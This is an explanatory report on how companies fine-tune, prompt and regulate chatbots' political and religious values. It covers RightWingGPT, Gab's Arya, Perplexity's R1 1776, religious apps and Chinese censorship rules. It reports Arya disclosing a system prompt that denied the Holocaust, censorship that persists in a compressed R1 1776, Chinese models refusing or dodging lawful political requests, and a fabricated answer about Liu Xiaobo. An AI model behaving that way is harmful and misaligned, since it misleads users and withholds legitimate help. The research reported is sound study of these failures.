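Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than a prompt does, and it can be inexpensive. In early 2023, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on about 5,000 examples of right-leaning answers. He wanted a counterpart to ChatGPT, which had scored on the left in political quizzes he gave it. He called his model RightWingGPT and put the computing cost of building and testing it at less than $300.

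RightWingGPT scored on the right in political quizzes, as Rozado intended. But he had taken some of its training examples from such quizzes, so the scores show that a model can learn to give the answers it was taught. They are weaker evidence of how it would write on a subject the examples didn't cover.

Later that year Rozado built three models with broader training material. He trained LeftWingGPT on magazines such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker, a new RightWingGPT on National Review and The American Conservative, and DepolarizingGPT on the work of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank that tries to reconcile opposing political positions. A public website showed all three models' answers to the same question side by side. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado reported that each model's quiz results roughly matched the political position he had intended.

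His first model also shows the risk of building on a model that another company controls. OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, and the models that customers had fine-tuned from them stopped working. Someone who had built a business on RightWingGPT would have had to start again with a newer model, which might have behaved differently.

### Gab's own model, and everyone else's

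Andrew Torba calls Arya "our own model" in the email that Blue Square Alliance published. He could mean that Gab trained it from scratch, fine-tuned an open-weight model, or wrote a system prompt for a model it rents. The cost of training a base model makes the first unlikely, and there is some evidence for the other two.

In February 2024 WIRED could not determine which model Gab's chatbots used, but one of them, Arya, revealed its instructions when asked. These included treating the Holocaust as exaggerated and climate change as a scam. So at least part of Arya's ideological slant then came from a system prompt, which anyone with access to a model could have written in an afternoon.

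By 2025 Gab had probably gone further and fine-tuned a model for its chatbot, Arya. The Brookings researchers took Arya's conservative quiz answers as a sign that the fine-tuning had worked. But Arya sometimes garbled its answers, writing "agreeStrongly" or "ly agreeStrong" instead of "Strongly agree". Leading commercial models rarely make mistakes like that, so Gab may have used a small model or damaged a better one by overtraining it on too little material. Either would be a hidden drawback of cheap fine-tuning, though the errors alone don't prove this happened.

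Gab also sells access to the models it complains about. On the App Store, it advertises Gab AI as offering GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek in one app, and promises that an "intent engine" will select the right model for each request. The company's description doesn't mention Arya, but customers do in their reviews. One praises Arya's "moral Christian base", and another points out that people who want a left-leaning conversation can switch to another model.

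A person who joins Gab to escape Silicon Valley's chatbots may therefore get an answer from one of them without asking for it. Some tests of Arya might also have measured Claude or GPT instead, if the tester typed questions into the app without choosing a model. It is unclear whether that happened, but anyone who tests Gab's chatbot in future should record which model answered.

### R1 1776

Perplexity has also taken another company's model, a foreign one, and changed its values. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and users soon found that it refused questions about subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre or answered with the Chinese government's position. Perplexity wanted R1's reasoning ability without the censorship, so in February 2025 it released a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

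Perplexity's experts listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese state censors. The company then trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise questions about these subjects in several languages. It used the classifier to find about 40,000 such questions from its own users who had allowed training on their data. It paired these questions with factual answers that included their reasoning, and trained R1 on the pairs.

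Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 questions, with human annotators and language models judging the answers. It reported that the model answered the sensitive questions and showed no measurable loss in mathematics or reasoning. In one example, which asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 had stated Beijing's position, while R1 1776 discussed the likely consequences for the company.

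The project is strong evidence that a provider can replace one set of values and keep nearly everything else, including the skills DeepSeek spent most of its money developing. It was harder than writing a prompt, because Perplexity needed specialists, good answers to awkward questions and a large stock of real conversations, which a new company with few users would not have.

Retraining may also leave some of the original model's behaviour in place. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for subjects it would not discuss. The uncompressed model showed little sign of Chinese censorship, but refusals in line with Chinese policy reappeared in a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Perplexity's training seems to have hidden some of the censorship rather than removed it.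 People often run compressed copies because they are cheaper, so a provider that changes a model's values should test the version its customers will use.

### Grok, the main exception

xAI trains Grok's base model itself and runs its own data centres. In 2024 it built the first of them, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and it said that the work took 122 days. Chips of that type sold for roughly $30,000 each, so they alone would have cost about $3 billion. That is about ten million times what Rozado spent on RightWingGPT.

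For that money, xAI controls things that Truth Social and Gab cannot. It chooses the data for Grok's first stage of training and decides when to replace the model, what to log and which safeguards to apply. No supplier can withdraw the model because of something Grok wrote. In June 2025 Musk announced a plan that only a company with its own base model could try. Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", correcting errors and filling gaps, and xAI would then train a new model on the result.

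So far, Grok's politics differ less from other chatbots' than the cost of this freedom suggests. xAI could have produced the clearest differences, in Grokipedia and on a few chosen issues, with cheaper methods. To make Grok differ more, Musk would need a lot of training text that expresses the outlook he wants, and a way to keep the model from losing its other skills.

xAI also depends on other companies. It buys its chips from Nvidia and reaches iPhone users through Apple, which it sued in August 2025, accusing Apple of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their stores over sexualised images that Grok had produced. Apple could not have edited a word of Grok's answers, but it could have made the chatbot much harder to get.

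Other providers can now rent Grok from xAI. America.gov runs partly on Grok, and a company that rents it has to accept Musk's choices, just as Gab accepts OpenAI's when it resells GPT.

### Cheap values and shared suppliers

One hopeful reading is that if changing a chatbot's values costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, a church, a party or a small country can have one that fits its outlook without raising $100 million. Rozado could offer three political outlooks on one website, and Gab's customers can compare Arya with Claude in the same app. Nobody has to persuade OpenAI to change ChatGPT for everyone. If only the owners of base models could choose a chatbot's values, a handful of companies would choose for everybody.

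The evidence supports the claim about price better than the claim about variety. Neither Truth Search AI nor Arya has been consistently conservative in tests. R1 1776 is the best example of a deep change to a model, but Perplexity had a narrow target and far more resources than most small providers.

The less hopeful reading is that rival chatbots inherit their suppliers' decisions, including those about logging. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would normally have deleted. Until late September the order covered many companies that rented OpenAI's models, as well as people who used ChatGPT directly. A small provider that had promised its customers prompt deletion might have been unable to keep that promise.

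Outages spread in the same way. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business took Perplexity offline, and Truth Search AI, which depends on Perplexity, may well have failed too. A month later a fault at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, disrupted ChatGPT and X on the same morning. X was affected even though Musk had invested heavily in his own data centres.

Suppliers can also act together against an unpopular customer. Microsoft's cloud business cut ties with Gab's social network in August 2018. After a Gab user murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue that October, PayPal, Stripe and the hosting company Joyent also withdrew, citing their rules against hate speech, according to Silicon Republic's *Stripe and Paypal step away from far-right social network Gab* (2018). GoDaddy, which had registered Gab's web address, dropped it as well. SPLC, a civil rights group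 that tracks extremism, reported that Gab went offline for six days and by January was relying on an obscure company called 2nd Amendment Processing to take card payments. Gab could eventually replace each supplier, but alternatives help less when they all object to the same thing. Apple rejected Gab's social app in 2016 but has so far carried its chatbot, Gab AI, whose listing uses Apple's standard licence agreement as its terms of use.

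Even so, suppliers do not impose the same terms on everyone. According to FedScoop, America.gov's privacy notice promises that its "AI providers do not retain your prompts or responses", so the government seems to have obtained terms that ordinary users of Gemini and Grok do not get by default. Smaller customers have less bargaining power, but they can download an open-weight model and run it without giving its developer access to their conversations. In 2025, a server with eight powerful Nvidia chips rented for around $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year. Such a server could run a mid-sized model for a modest number of customers, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one.

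The companies that own base models limit how far a small provider can change a chatbot's outlook, but they have much less control over how that provider treats its users. Gab or Truth Social could run an open-weight model, keep no logs and sell no advertising without building its own base model, as long as its business could pay for the server.

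## What do religious chatbots change, and what do they keep?

Religious companies have more reason than most to treat their users well. People may type things into a religious chatbot that they would otherwise tell only a priest, and most faiths condemn taking advantage of people in distress.

Three Christian products show how much these chatbots vary. Magisterium AI is a reference tool named after the Latin word for the Catholic Church's teaching authority. Bible Chat is a devotional app with more than 30 million downloads, The New York Times reported in September 2025. Text With Jesus simulates texting with biblical figures.

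| | Magisterium AI | Bible Chat | Text With Jesus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Longbeard, a private company | BookVitals, based in Romania and the US | Catloaf Software, Los Angeles |
| Model | Not named in its App Store listing | OpenAI is a listed supplier | ChatGPT, according to its January 2026 listing |
| Texts | More than 28,000 Church and scholarly documents | Promises "Scripture-based" encouragement | Whatever the model learned in training |
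| Who checks doctrine | Longbeard chooses the documents, and users can suggest more | Its privacy policy names nobody | No pastors took a direct part in development |
| Price | 90 free questions a week; the Pro plan cost $3.99 a month in 2025 | Takes payments through Apple, Google and Stripe | Free to download, with purchases from $2.99 to $199.99 |

The Vatican has not formally approved Magisterium AI, as Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* points out. Longbeard also supplies it to other companies, including Hallow, a Catholic prayer app that uses it as its built-in assistant. Ang (2025), in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, counted 353 Pro accounts in April 2025. At $3.99 each, these would bring in about $1,400 a month, which could hardly pay for all this. Longbeard also sells plans to organisations and seeks investors.

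Fanar, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, is a rough Muslim counterpart. It is a general Arabic-language assistant with a separate retrieval system for Islamic questions. The institute trained one of Fanar's first two models from scratch and built the other on Google's open-weight model Gemma.

### A library or a costume

Magisterium AI's App Store listing says that the chatbot draws its answers from a "vector database" of Church documents. Systems of this kind usually work as follows:

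1. The company splits each document into short passages. Software turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When someone asks a question, the software turns that into a vector too and looks for the passages closest to it. If *q* is the question's vector and *p* a passage's, a common measure of closeness is (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which approaches 1 as the two meanings converge.
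3. The system gives the closest passages to a language model and instructs it to answer from them.
4. The model writes the answer, and the app adds links to the passages so that the reader can check them.

This library of 27,000 Church documents is far too small to teach a model to write fluently in dozens of languages, so Magisterium AI must rely on a model trained on much more text. People often confuse the library with the model's training data. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025), for example, described the documents as the model's only sources. Longbeard plans to release its own Catholic language model, called Ephrem.

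The search in step 2 finds passages on the right subject but does not account for their authority. Soon after the launch in 2023, a user asked why women cannot be ordained, and Magisterium AI cited a medieval text attributed to Thomas Aquinas that described women as being in a "state of subjection". Longbeard had fixed that answer by 2025. Ang also asked about blessings and told the chatbot to ignore *Fiducia Supplicans*, the 2023 Vatican declaration that allowed priests to bless same-sex couples. It cited the declaration anyway, probably because naming a document in a question makes the search more likely to find it. Ang recommends ranking sources by date, by authority and by whether their language still suits modern readers. These criteria can conflict, since Aquinas is older than most theologians but has more authority.

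Text With Jesus started with a much simpler method. Its developer, Stéphane Peter, summarised his instructions to ChatGPT as "You are Jesus, or you are Moses, or whoever" in Religion News Service's *New AI app lets users text with Jesus and other biblical figures* (2023). The model then answered in character from what it had learned in training. A developer can use this method without a library or a theologian. Peter has said he is "not particularly religious at the moment" and consulted no Christian advisers, according to Rees Green's *Controversial Jesus chatbot booms, despite founder not being a Christian*.

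A persona can also make claims that no document could confirm or refute. When Ang told GPT-4o, playing Jesus, that he often seemed absent, it replied, "My beloved, I have never left your side." A reader who doubts Magisterium AI's account of the death penalty can check it against the catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. Hallow's *Magisterium AI FAQ* explains that new users see a full-screen notice that the assistant is not for spiritual direction and that they should take personal matters to a priest. Catloaf, by contrast, advertises "guidance tailored to your spiritual needs".

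### How accurate they are

In January 2025 Ang put three hard questions to Magisterium AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Truthly, another Catholic app. The first was how Pope Francis's remark that all religions are paths to God fits with earlier Church teaching. Ang preferred Magisterium AI's answer to ChatGPT's, while Truthly wrongly questioned whether Francis had said it. The second was how to reconcile Aquinas's support for the death penalty with the modern ban, and ChatGPT and Truthly did about as well as Magisterium AI. Gemini declined to answer either.

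The third question concerned medieval popes who had let abbots ordain monks, although canon law reserves ordination to bishops. ChatGPT said that an abbot who was not a bishop could not validly confer major orders, but the Church has never ruled this in these cases. Magisterium AI and Gemini handled the exceptions well, but Magisterium AI cited only the canon law code for its historical explanation. Three questions with a single judge are weak evidence, and Longbeard had given Ang confidential documents for the study. If the results are representative, the Catholic library helps somewhat, but a good general model does almost as well without it.

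Choosing the library also means choosing sides within a faith. The Religion News Service column *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching* describes asking Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. The chatbot answered that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained deacons, and cited two articles from a conservative journal. The columnist objected that the question is still open. In December 2025, a Vatican commission advised against ordaining women as deacons but said its judgment was not definitive, so the columnist seems to be right. The citations did let the columnist see where the claim came from.

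General models differ widely on religion too. Graham (2025), in *AI Christian Benchmark*, tested seven of them for The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, on seven of the questions about Christianity that people most often search for on Google. Seven Christian scholars graded the answers against the Nicene Creed and historic Protestant confessions, according to Gloo's *Can We Trust AI with the Truth About Faith?* Two models nudged readers towards Christianity, two nudged them away and three gave pluralist answers, as a later presentation to the G20 Interfaith Forum, *AI Christian Benchmark IF20 Presentation 1* (2026), summarises. The team had expected little variation because the models share technology and data.

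China's DeepSeek gave the most orthodox answers, and Meta's Llama scored lowest. On whether Jesus rose from the dead, DeepSeek's answer was that believers consider it a fact and many scholars consider it highly probable. Llama's answer cited the limited empirical evidence. The graders were measuring agreement with a creed, so a historian or a Muslim might have ranked those two answers in the opposite order. The result should still interest anyone choosing a Christian chatbot, because the top-scoring model came from a company that must uphold "core socialist values" and doesn't market it to Christians.

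The Bible Society, a British charity, tested five popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Bible GPT. It found that they often gave a US evangelical reading of the Bible without mentioning that other Christians disagree, according to Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots*. A group of faith-based universities tested 14 general models on hundreds of ethical questions, some from real ChatGPT transcripts, and reported systematic religious bias, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*.

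Gloo, whose Christian chatbot serves churches, says that its models beat others by more than 30 points on the "Faith" part of its own benchmark. This lead is weak evidence of better theology. The benchmark rewards "biblical grounding", according to *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), so a model that Gloo tuned on Christian material ought to do well on it.

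Tests on Islamic law show a more practical danger. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), the leading general models answered 65% to 68% of questions correctly and declined to answer fewer than 4%. So for at least 28% of the questions, they gave a wrong or incomplete answer instead of admitting uncertainty. The researchers warn that a mistaken ruling could invalidate someone's worship, and that many errors are too subtle for a layperson to notice.

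*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested whether models could give the rulings of each of the four main Sunni schools of law, in Arabic and English. Every model did worse in Arabic than in English. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and Fanar, which was built for Arabic speakers, were better at declining to answer when they should. That caution may matter more than a few points of accuracy if people act on the rulings.

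### What happens to a prayer request

European data protection law treats data about religious belief as sensitive, like data about health and sexual orientation, and companies normally need explicit consent to process it. Almost every conversation with a religious chatbot falls into this category. In the United States, the law generally keeps what a penitent tells a priest from being used in court, but that protection almost certainly doesn't extend to what someone tells an app.

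BibleChat's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company collect users' conversations and details of their church, denomination and beliefs, and use all of this to train its AI models. The service providers listed include OpenAI, Meta, TikTok and Google Ads. The company keeps data for up to five years after a person stops using the service or deletes the account, whichever is later, though users can ask it to delete their data sooner.

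Most of this is ordinary for a consumer app. Shopping and fitness apps also use Meta and Google for advertising, and many keep data after a customer leaves. The policy does not say that Bible Chat gives Meta or TikTok anyone's prayers. It lists profile data, but not the text of conversations, for use in promotional messages, including promotions for other companies' products. The profile data does include denomination and beliefs, however, so the company could use a person's faith to decide what to promote to them.

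Other terms follow from the religious subject. Bible Chat asks for express consent to process sensitive data and lets users withdraw it by email, but users who refuse processing the app needs to function can no longer use it. That is partly unavoidable, since a chatbot has to process a question about sin to answer it. A less obvious clause lets the company process personal data, including conversations, to fulfil contracts with third parties, and gives "agreements with religious organizations" as an example. The policy does not explain what such an agreement might involve, though users who are having doubts about their church would have good reason to want to know.

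In June 2026, the Apple privacy label for Catloaf Software's *Text With Jesus* listed "User Content" among the data the app may use to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Developers fill in these labels themselves, and Apple's category is broad, so "User Content" does not necessarily mean the chats. The label is still alarming for an app that invites people to confide in Jesus and that Apple rates as suitable for children from the age of four.

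The Catholic products look better on privacy. Hallow promises that nobody uses customers' questions to train the model, and Magisterium AI's label lists no tracking. The label doesn't list user content either, which may be an oversight, because customers can pin answers, which Longbeard must store somewhere.

Small Christian apps show that a different policy is feasible. BibleJesus' *Privacy Policy* rules out selling religious data or using it for advertising, though it counts installing the app as explicit consent, which a European regulator might not accept. Gospify sends its users' messages to Anthropic and says that Anthropic's terms prevent training on them. It deletes accounts within seven days of a request, and its other study tools work offline without the chatbot. But religious branding doesn't guarantee such terms. Bible Genius (2026) warns that messages to its assistant may reveal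 religious beliefs, and it also processes advertising identifiers. The Mozilla Foundation criticised Pray.com, a prayer app, for reserving the right to buy data about its users, including their religious affiliation.

### Reminders, voicemails and memory

Bible Chat may send promotional push notifications, as many apps do. Some Bible apps also count streaks, the number of days in a row that someone has opened them, as the popular Bible reader YouVersion has done for years. It is hard to say whether such features exploit believers, because religions organised people's days around regular prayer long before phones existed, and a user may want a reminder to pray at noon. It is easier to judge a reminder to buy something, or a feature that makes people feel guilty for missing a day when their faith requires no daily reading.

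Text With Jesus personalises its service further. Its figures can "learn facts about you" to make each conversation "more engaging and personal", and they can leave voicemails. Every user gets a few voicemail credits, subscribers get more each month, and anyone can buy extra packs. Games and companion apps use similar methods, but Text With Jesus sells messages that imitate the voice of someone the customer may worship.

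Most people seem to use Magisterium AI only briefly. Between its launch in 2023 and April 2025, about 510,000 people sent it roughly 2.06 million prompts, an average of four each, though a small group may have used it heavily. Hallow's customers cannot remove its version of the assistant from the app's home screen, which looks more like an ordinary attempt to increase use.

### What believers say

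Many believers welcome these tools. CatholicMom's *AI for Catholics* recommends six apps by Catholic developers, as long as people don't use them as a substitute for other people or the sacraments. Matthew Harvey Sanders, Longbeard's founder, compares AI to the printing press and thinks it could be one of history's greatest vehicles for evangelisation. He told Crux, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has sponsored for years, that banning AI would only push Catholics towards chatbots the Church can't see or shape (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). He also warned of the models' false affection and of running the Church's teaching on systems the Church does not control. The second warning also applies to his own product, at least until Longbeard has its own model.

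*The new artificial intelligence gospel*, a commentary from North-West University in South Africa, points out that no church created or endorsed the Jesus chatbots and that the companies behind them have reason to teach whatever keeps people online. Its account of the incentives is plausible, but it does not measure how the chatbots' theology has changed.

Dennis Petri, who directs the International Institute for Religious Freedom, objects to chatbots even when they share their users' convictions. He explained why he declined an invitation to help train a conservative one in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* in July 2026. If a system prompt can install a worldview, he argues, the worldview is only "a costume". He puts Gloo's chatbot in the same category because he says it adjusts its spiritual answers to what each user already believes.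 Petri would rather have a tool that helps him find out when he is wrong, which he associates with education and discipleship.

Petri is right about the commercial temptation, but adapting to a tradition is different from agreeing with the user. A Baptist who asks about infant baptism may reasonably want the Baptist answer. If he asks whether he may leave his wife, a chatbot faithful to his church might well tell him something he doesn't want to hear. Gloo complains that general models lean towards "non-judgement or emotional comfort" and neglect repentance. One lifelong Catholic wrote in an App Store review that Magisterium AI had changed his thinking about the saints and Mary.

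A religious chatbot could therefore flatter its users less than a political one, if its maker is willing to let it rebuke a paying customer. The doctrinal tests above cannot show whether any religious chatbot flatters less. Sanders wants the Vatican to help create a benchmark for fidelity to Church teaching, which could catch errors like the one about women deacons. The benchmark would also need long personal conversations to catch flattery, with a simulated user who is plainly in the wrong and wants to be told they are right.

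## What does state alignment change in Chinese chatbots?

Longbeard chose to build a Catholic chatbot and could change its mind. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no such choice at home, where the law requires them to follow "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. For chatbot makers, the phrase mostly refers to things their products must not say.

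### The law and the exam

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 contains the values clause and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release.

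Political scientists Pan and Xu describe this in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* as an extension of China's older censorship system, in which companies censor content and the CAC can fine them or shut them down if they fail to. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

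A national standard, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets out the safety requirements that companies should be able to meet. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but it exists partly to support registration, so ignoring it would be risky for a company. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped to draft it.

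The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, defamation and unreliable medical information. Companies test their models against question banks they write themselves.

| Test | Minimum material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
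| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on socialist values and discrimination | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data | Everything the company plans to use | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable to people, 98% to software |

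The third test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The model has to say something about the political system without inciting subversion or harming the national image, and repeating the official account is the safest way to do that.

The 90% pass mark is less strict on politics than it looks. Only 400 of the 2,000 questions have to concern socialist values, so a model could fail half of those and still pass if it got everything else right. The refusal test is much stricter. Pan and Xu also cite a Carnegie Endowment finding that the CAC's own audits focus on politically sensitive questions. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

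### From training data to deleted answers

Companies can comply at several stages of making a chatbot, starting with the training data. They can sample each source and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". During a government campaign against AI misuse in 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using data sources that officials considered questionable. Decades of censorship have also removed a lot of writing about protests from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it will have gaps even if its developer filters nothing.

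Some of the state's influence reaches American models in the same way, even though Anthropic and OpenAI never promised to respect Chinese doctrine. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature which found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. The researchers also trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, and its answers became more favorable to Beijing.

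Developers can then fine-tune the model to refuse certain questions. The standard suggests using the test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, so a high score may reveal little about how the model handles questions outside the question bank.

The last stage is a filter, separate from the model, that checks what users type and what the chatbot writes. The standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight socialist-values risks. Companies should also suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material. Early users of DeepSeek's app saw it begin to answer a question about Tiananmen Square and then replace the text with an apology. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, some questions bring up a suggestion to change the subject, and the whole conversation then disappears from the user's history.

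A filter of this kind runs on the provider's computers, so people who download an open-weight model don't get it. They do get the gaps in its training data and any refusals it learned in fine-tuning, which is why Perplexity had to retrain DeepSeek's R1 to make R1 1776. The standard is also meant to cover models that run on phones and laptops, whose providers should include a keyword filter on the device and keep safety logs that the device can upload when it reconnects. But a programmer in Brazil who downloads Qwen's weights and runs them on a rented server can leave the filter out.

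### Refusals and errors

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%.

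DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that part of the study. BaiChuan's rate was only about 8%, perhaps because it refused many of the questions it would have got wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An invented answer can do more harm than a refusal, since a reader who has never heard of Liu has no reason to look further.

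Chinese law is the most likely cause of the gap, but Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved it. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. The language of the question mattered less than the country the model came from, which suggests that Chinese training text is not the whole explanation either. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect, but it also came out of academic research, which might explain its openness equally well. Most of the models date from 2023. The tests used APIs, so they could not record conversations that disappear from an app.

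*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with current models and a better method. The researchers asked Chinese and American models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

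| Where the activity takes place | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign country | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the task was the same. American models were also more cautious about China, so some of the caution may come from shared training data or ordinary safety training.

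The Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people most often, at 60%, compared with 33% for requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% of requests to organise it. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might mobilise people.

The chatbots are less tolerant of criticism than that research would predict. They refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four correctly classified them as involving no organising 95% of the time. The companies may be cautious because a forbidden answer could harm them far more than an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation but cannot separate it from the effects of training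 data or of safety training on other subjects.

The models avoided the request without openly refusing, for instance by recommending official channels, in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. Tests that count only refusals or use only English will therefore miss some of the censorship.

Chinese models are more restrictive about some political subjects, but not all. Liu and colleagues also compared responses to plainly harmful requests, such as help with rigging an election, and found no statistically significant sign that Chinese models were especially cautious about the political ones. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about those from other regions. On subjects related to China, the effect of state alignment is much larger and more consistent than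 anything researchers have measured in Grok or Arya.

### New rules on emotional dependence

The Chinese state also regulates how companies treat their users. On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), for chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with people. The CAC and four other government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. A full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), makes it possible to compare the two versions.

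| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | After two hours, remind the user to pause | Every two hours, remind the user to watch the time |
| Flattery | No specific ban | No excessive pandering that causes dependence or addiction and damages real relationships |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18; guardian's consent for other such services under 14 |
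| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Ban removed |
| Risk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on chats | Separate consent needed for any chats | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information in chats |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 |

The final rules also prohibit companies from making emotional dependence or addiction a goal of the service. If someone shows signs of either, the chatbot must display a prominent reminder that they are talking to an AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. Children's accounts must have a special mode that lets parents limit spending and block particular characters.

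These provisions concern engagement, and the one on flattery comes close to a legal ban on sycophancy. But it is narrow, because a regulator would have to show that the flattery was excessive, caused dependence and damaged the user's relationships. A chatbot that praised every business idea its users had, without damaging their relationships, would probably not violate it. The reminder is also weak, since the user can dismiss it and carry on.

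The final companion rules dropped most of the draft's limits on training with users' chats. The draft would have required companies to get consent before training on any companion chat. The final rules require separate consent only for sensitive information, which in Chinese law includes health, religious belief and financial accounts. The national standard for all chatbots already recommended that. It also recommends that users be able to turn off training on what they type, in no more than about four clicks from the main screen. The companion rules mainly make part of that standard binding. Whether DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi offer their users more than this depends on their own privacy terms.

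Protecting people from dependence can also mean collecting more data about them. The draft told providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence "so long as user privacy is protected" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final rules drop that general instruction, but companies must still notice extreme distress and signs of addiction, which they can hardly do without analysing conversations. They must also ask for users' ages and details such as a guardian or emergency contact, and their safety assessments must cover users' ages and how long people use the service.

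### How much the rules change

The rules apply only to services that provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless these involve such interaction, so most of what people do with DeepSeek or Qwen falls outside them. For example, a chatbot doesn't have to show a reminder to a student who spends six hours getting help with an essay.

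The boundary is harder to draw when somebody uses a general assistant to talk about a divorce every night. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for imprecise definitions and for not making clear which companies they regulate. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That would help when a companion runs on another company's model and each company might plausibly say the other is responsible.

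Large companies have still taken the rules seriously. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba decided to withdraw user-created agents, including custom companions, from Doubao and Qwen before the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao also announced that it was suspending its agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The companies probably gave up some engagement, since people may spend a lot of time with characters they designed. The companies may bring back a compliant version of the feature.

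It is unclear whether regulators have punished anyone under the new rules. The fines would hardly trouble a large company. For the Qwen app, which has 100 million monthly users, the maximum is 0.002 yuan per user. Regulators' other powers matter much more. They can order a provider to stop offering a service. Companies must also complete a safety assessment before launching a companion app, and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that these assessments have been done and remove apps that break the rules. A company that depends on the CAC's goodwill to release its next model also has reason to obey.

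### Is this socialism or consumer protection?

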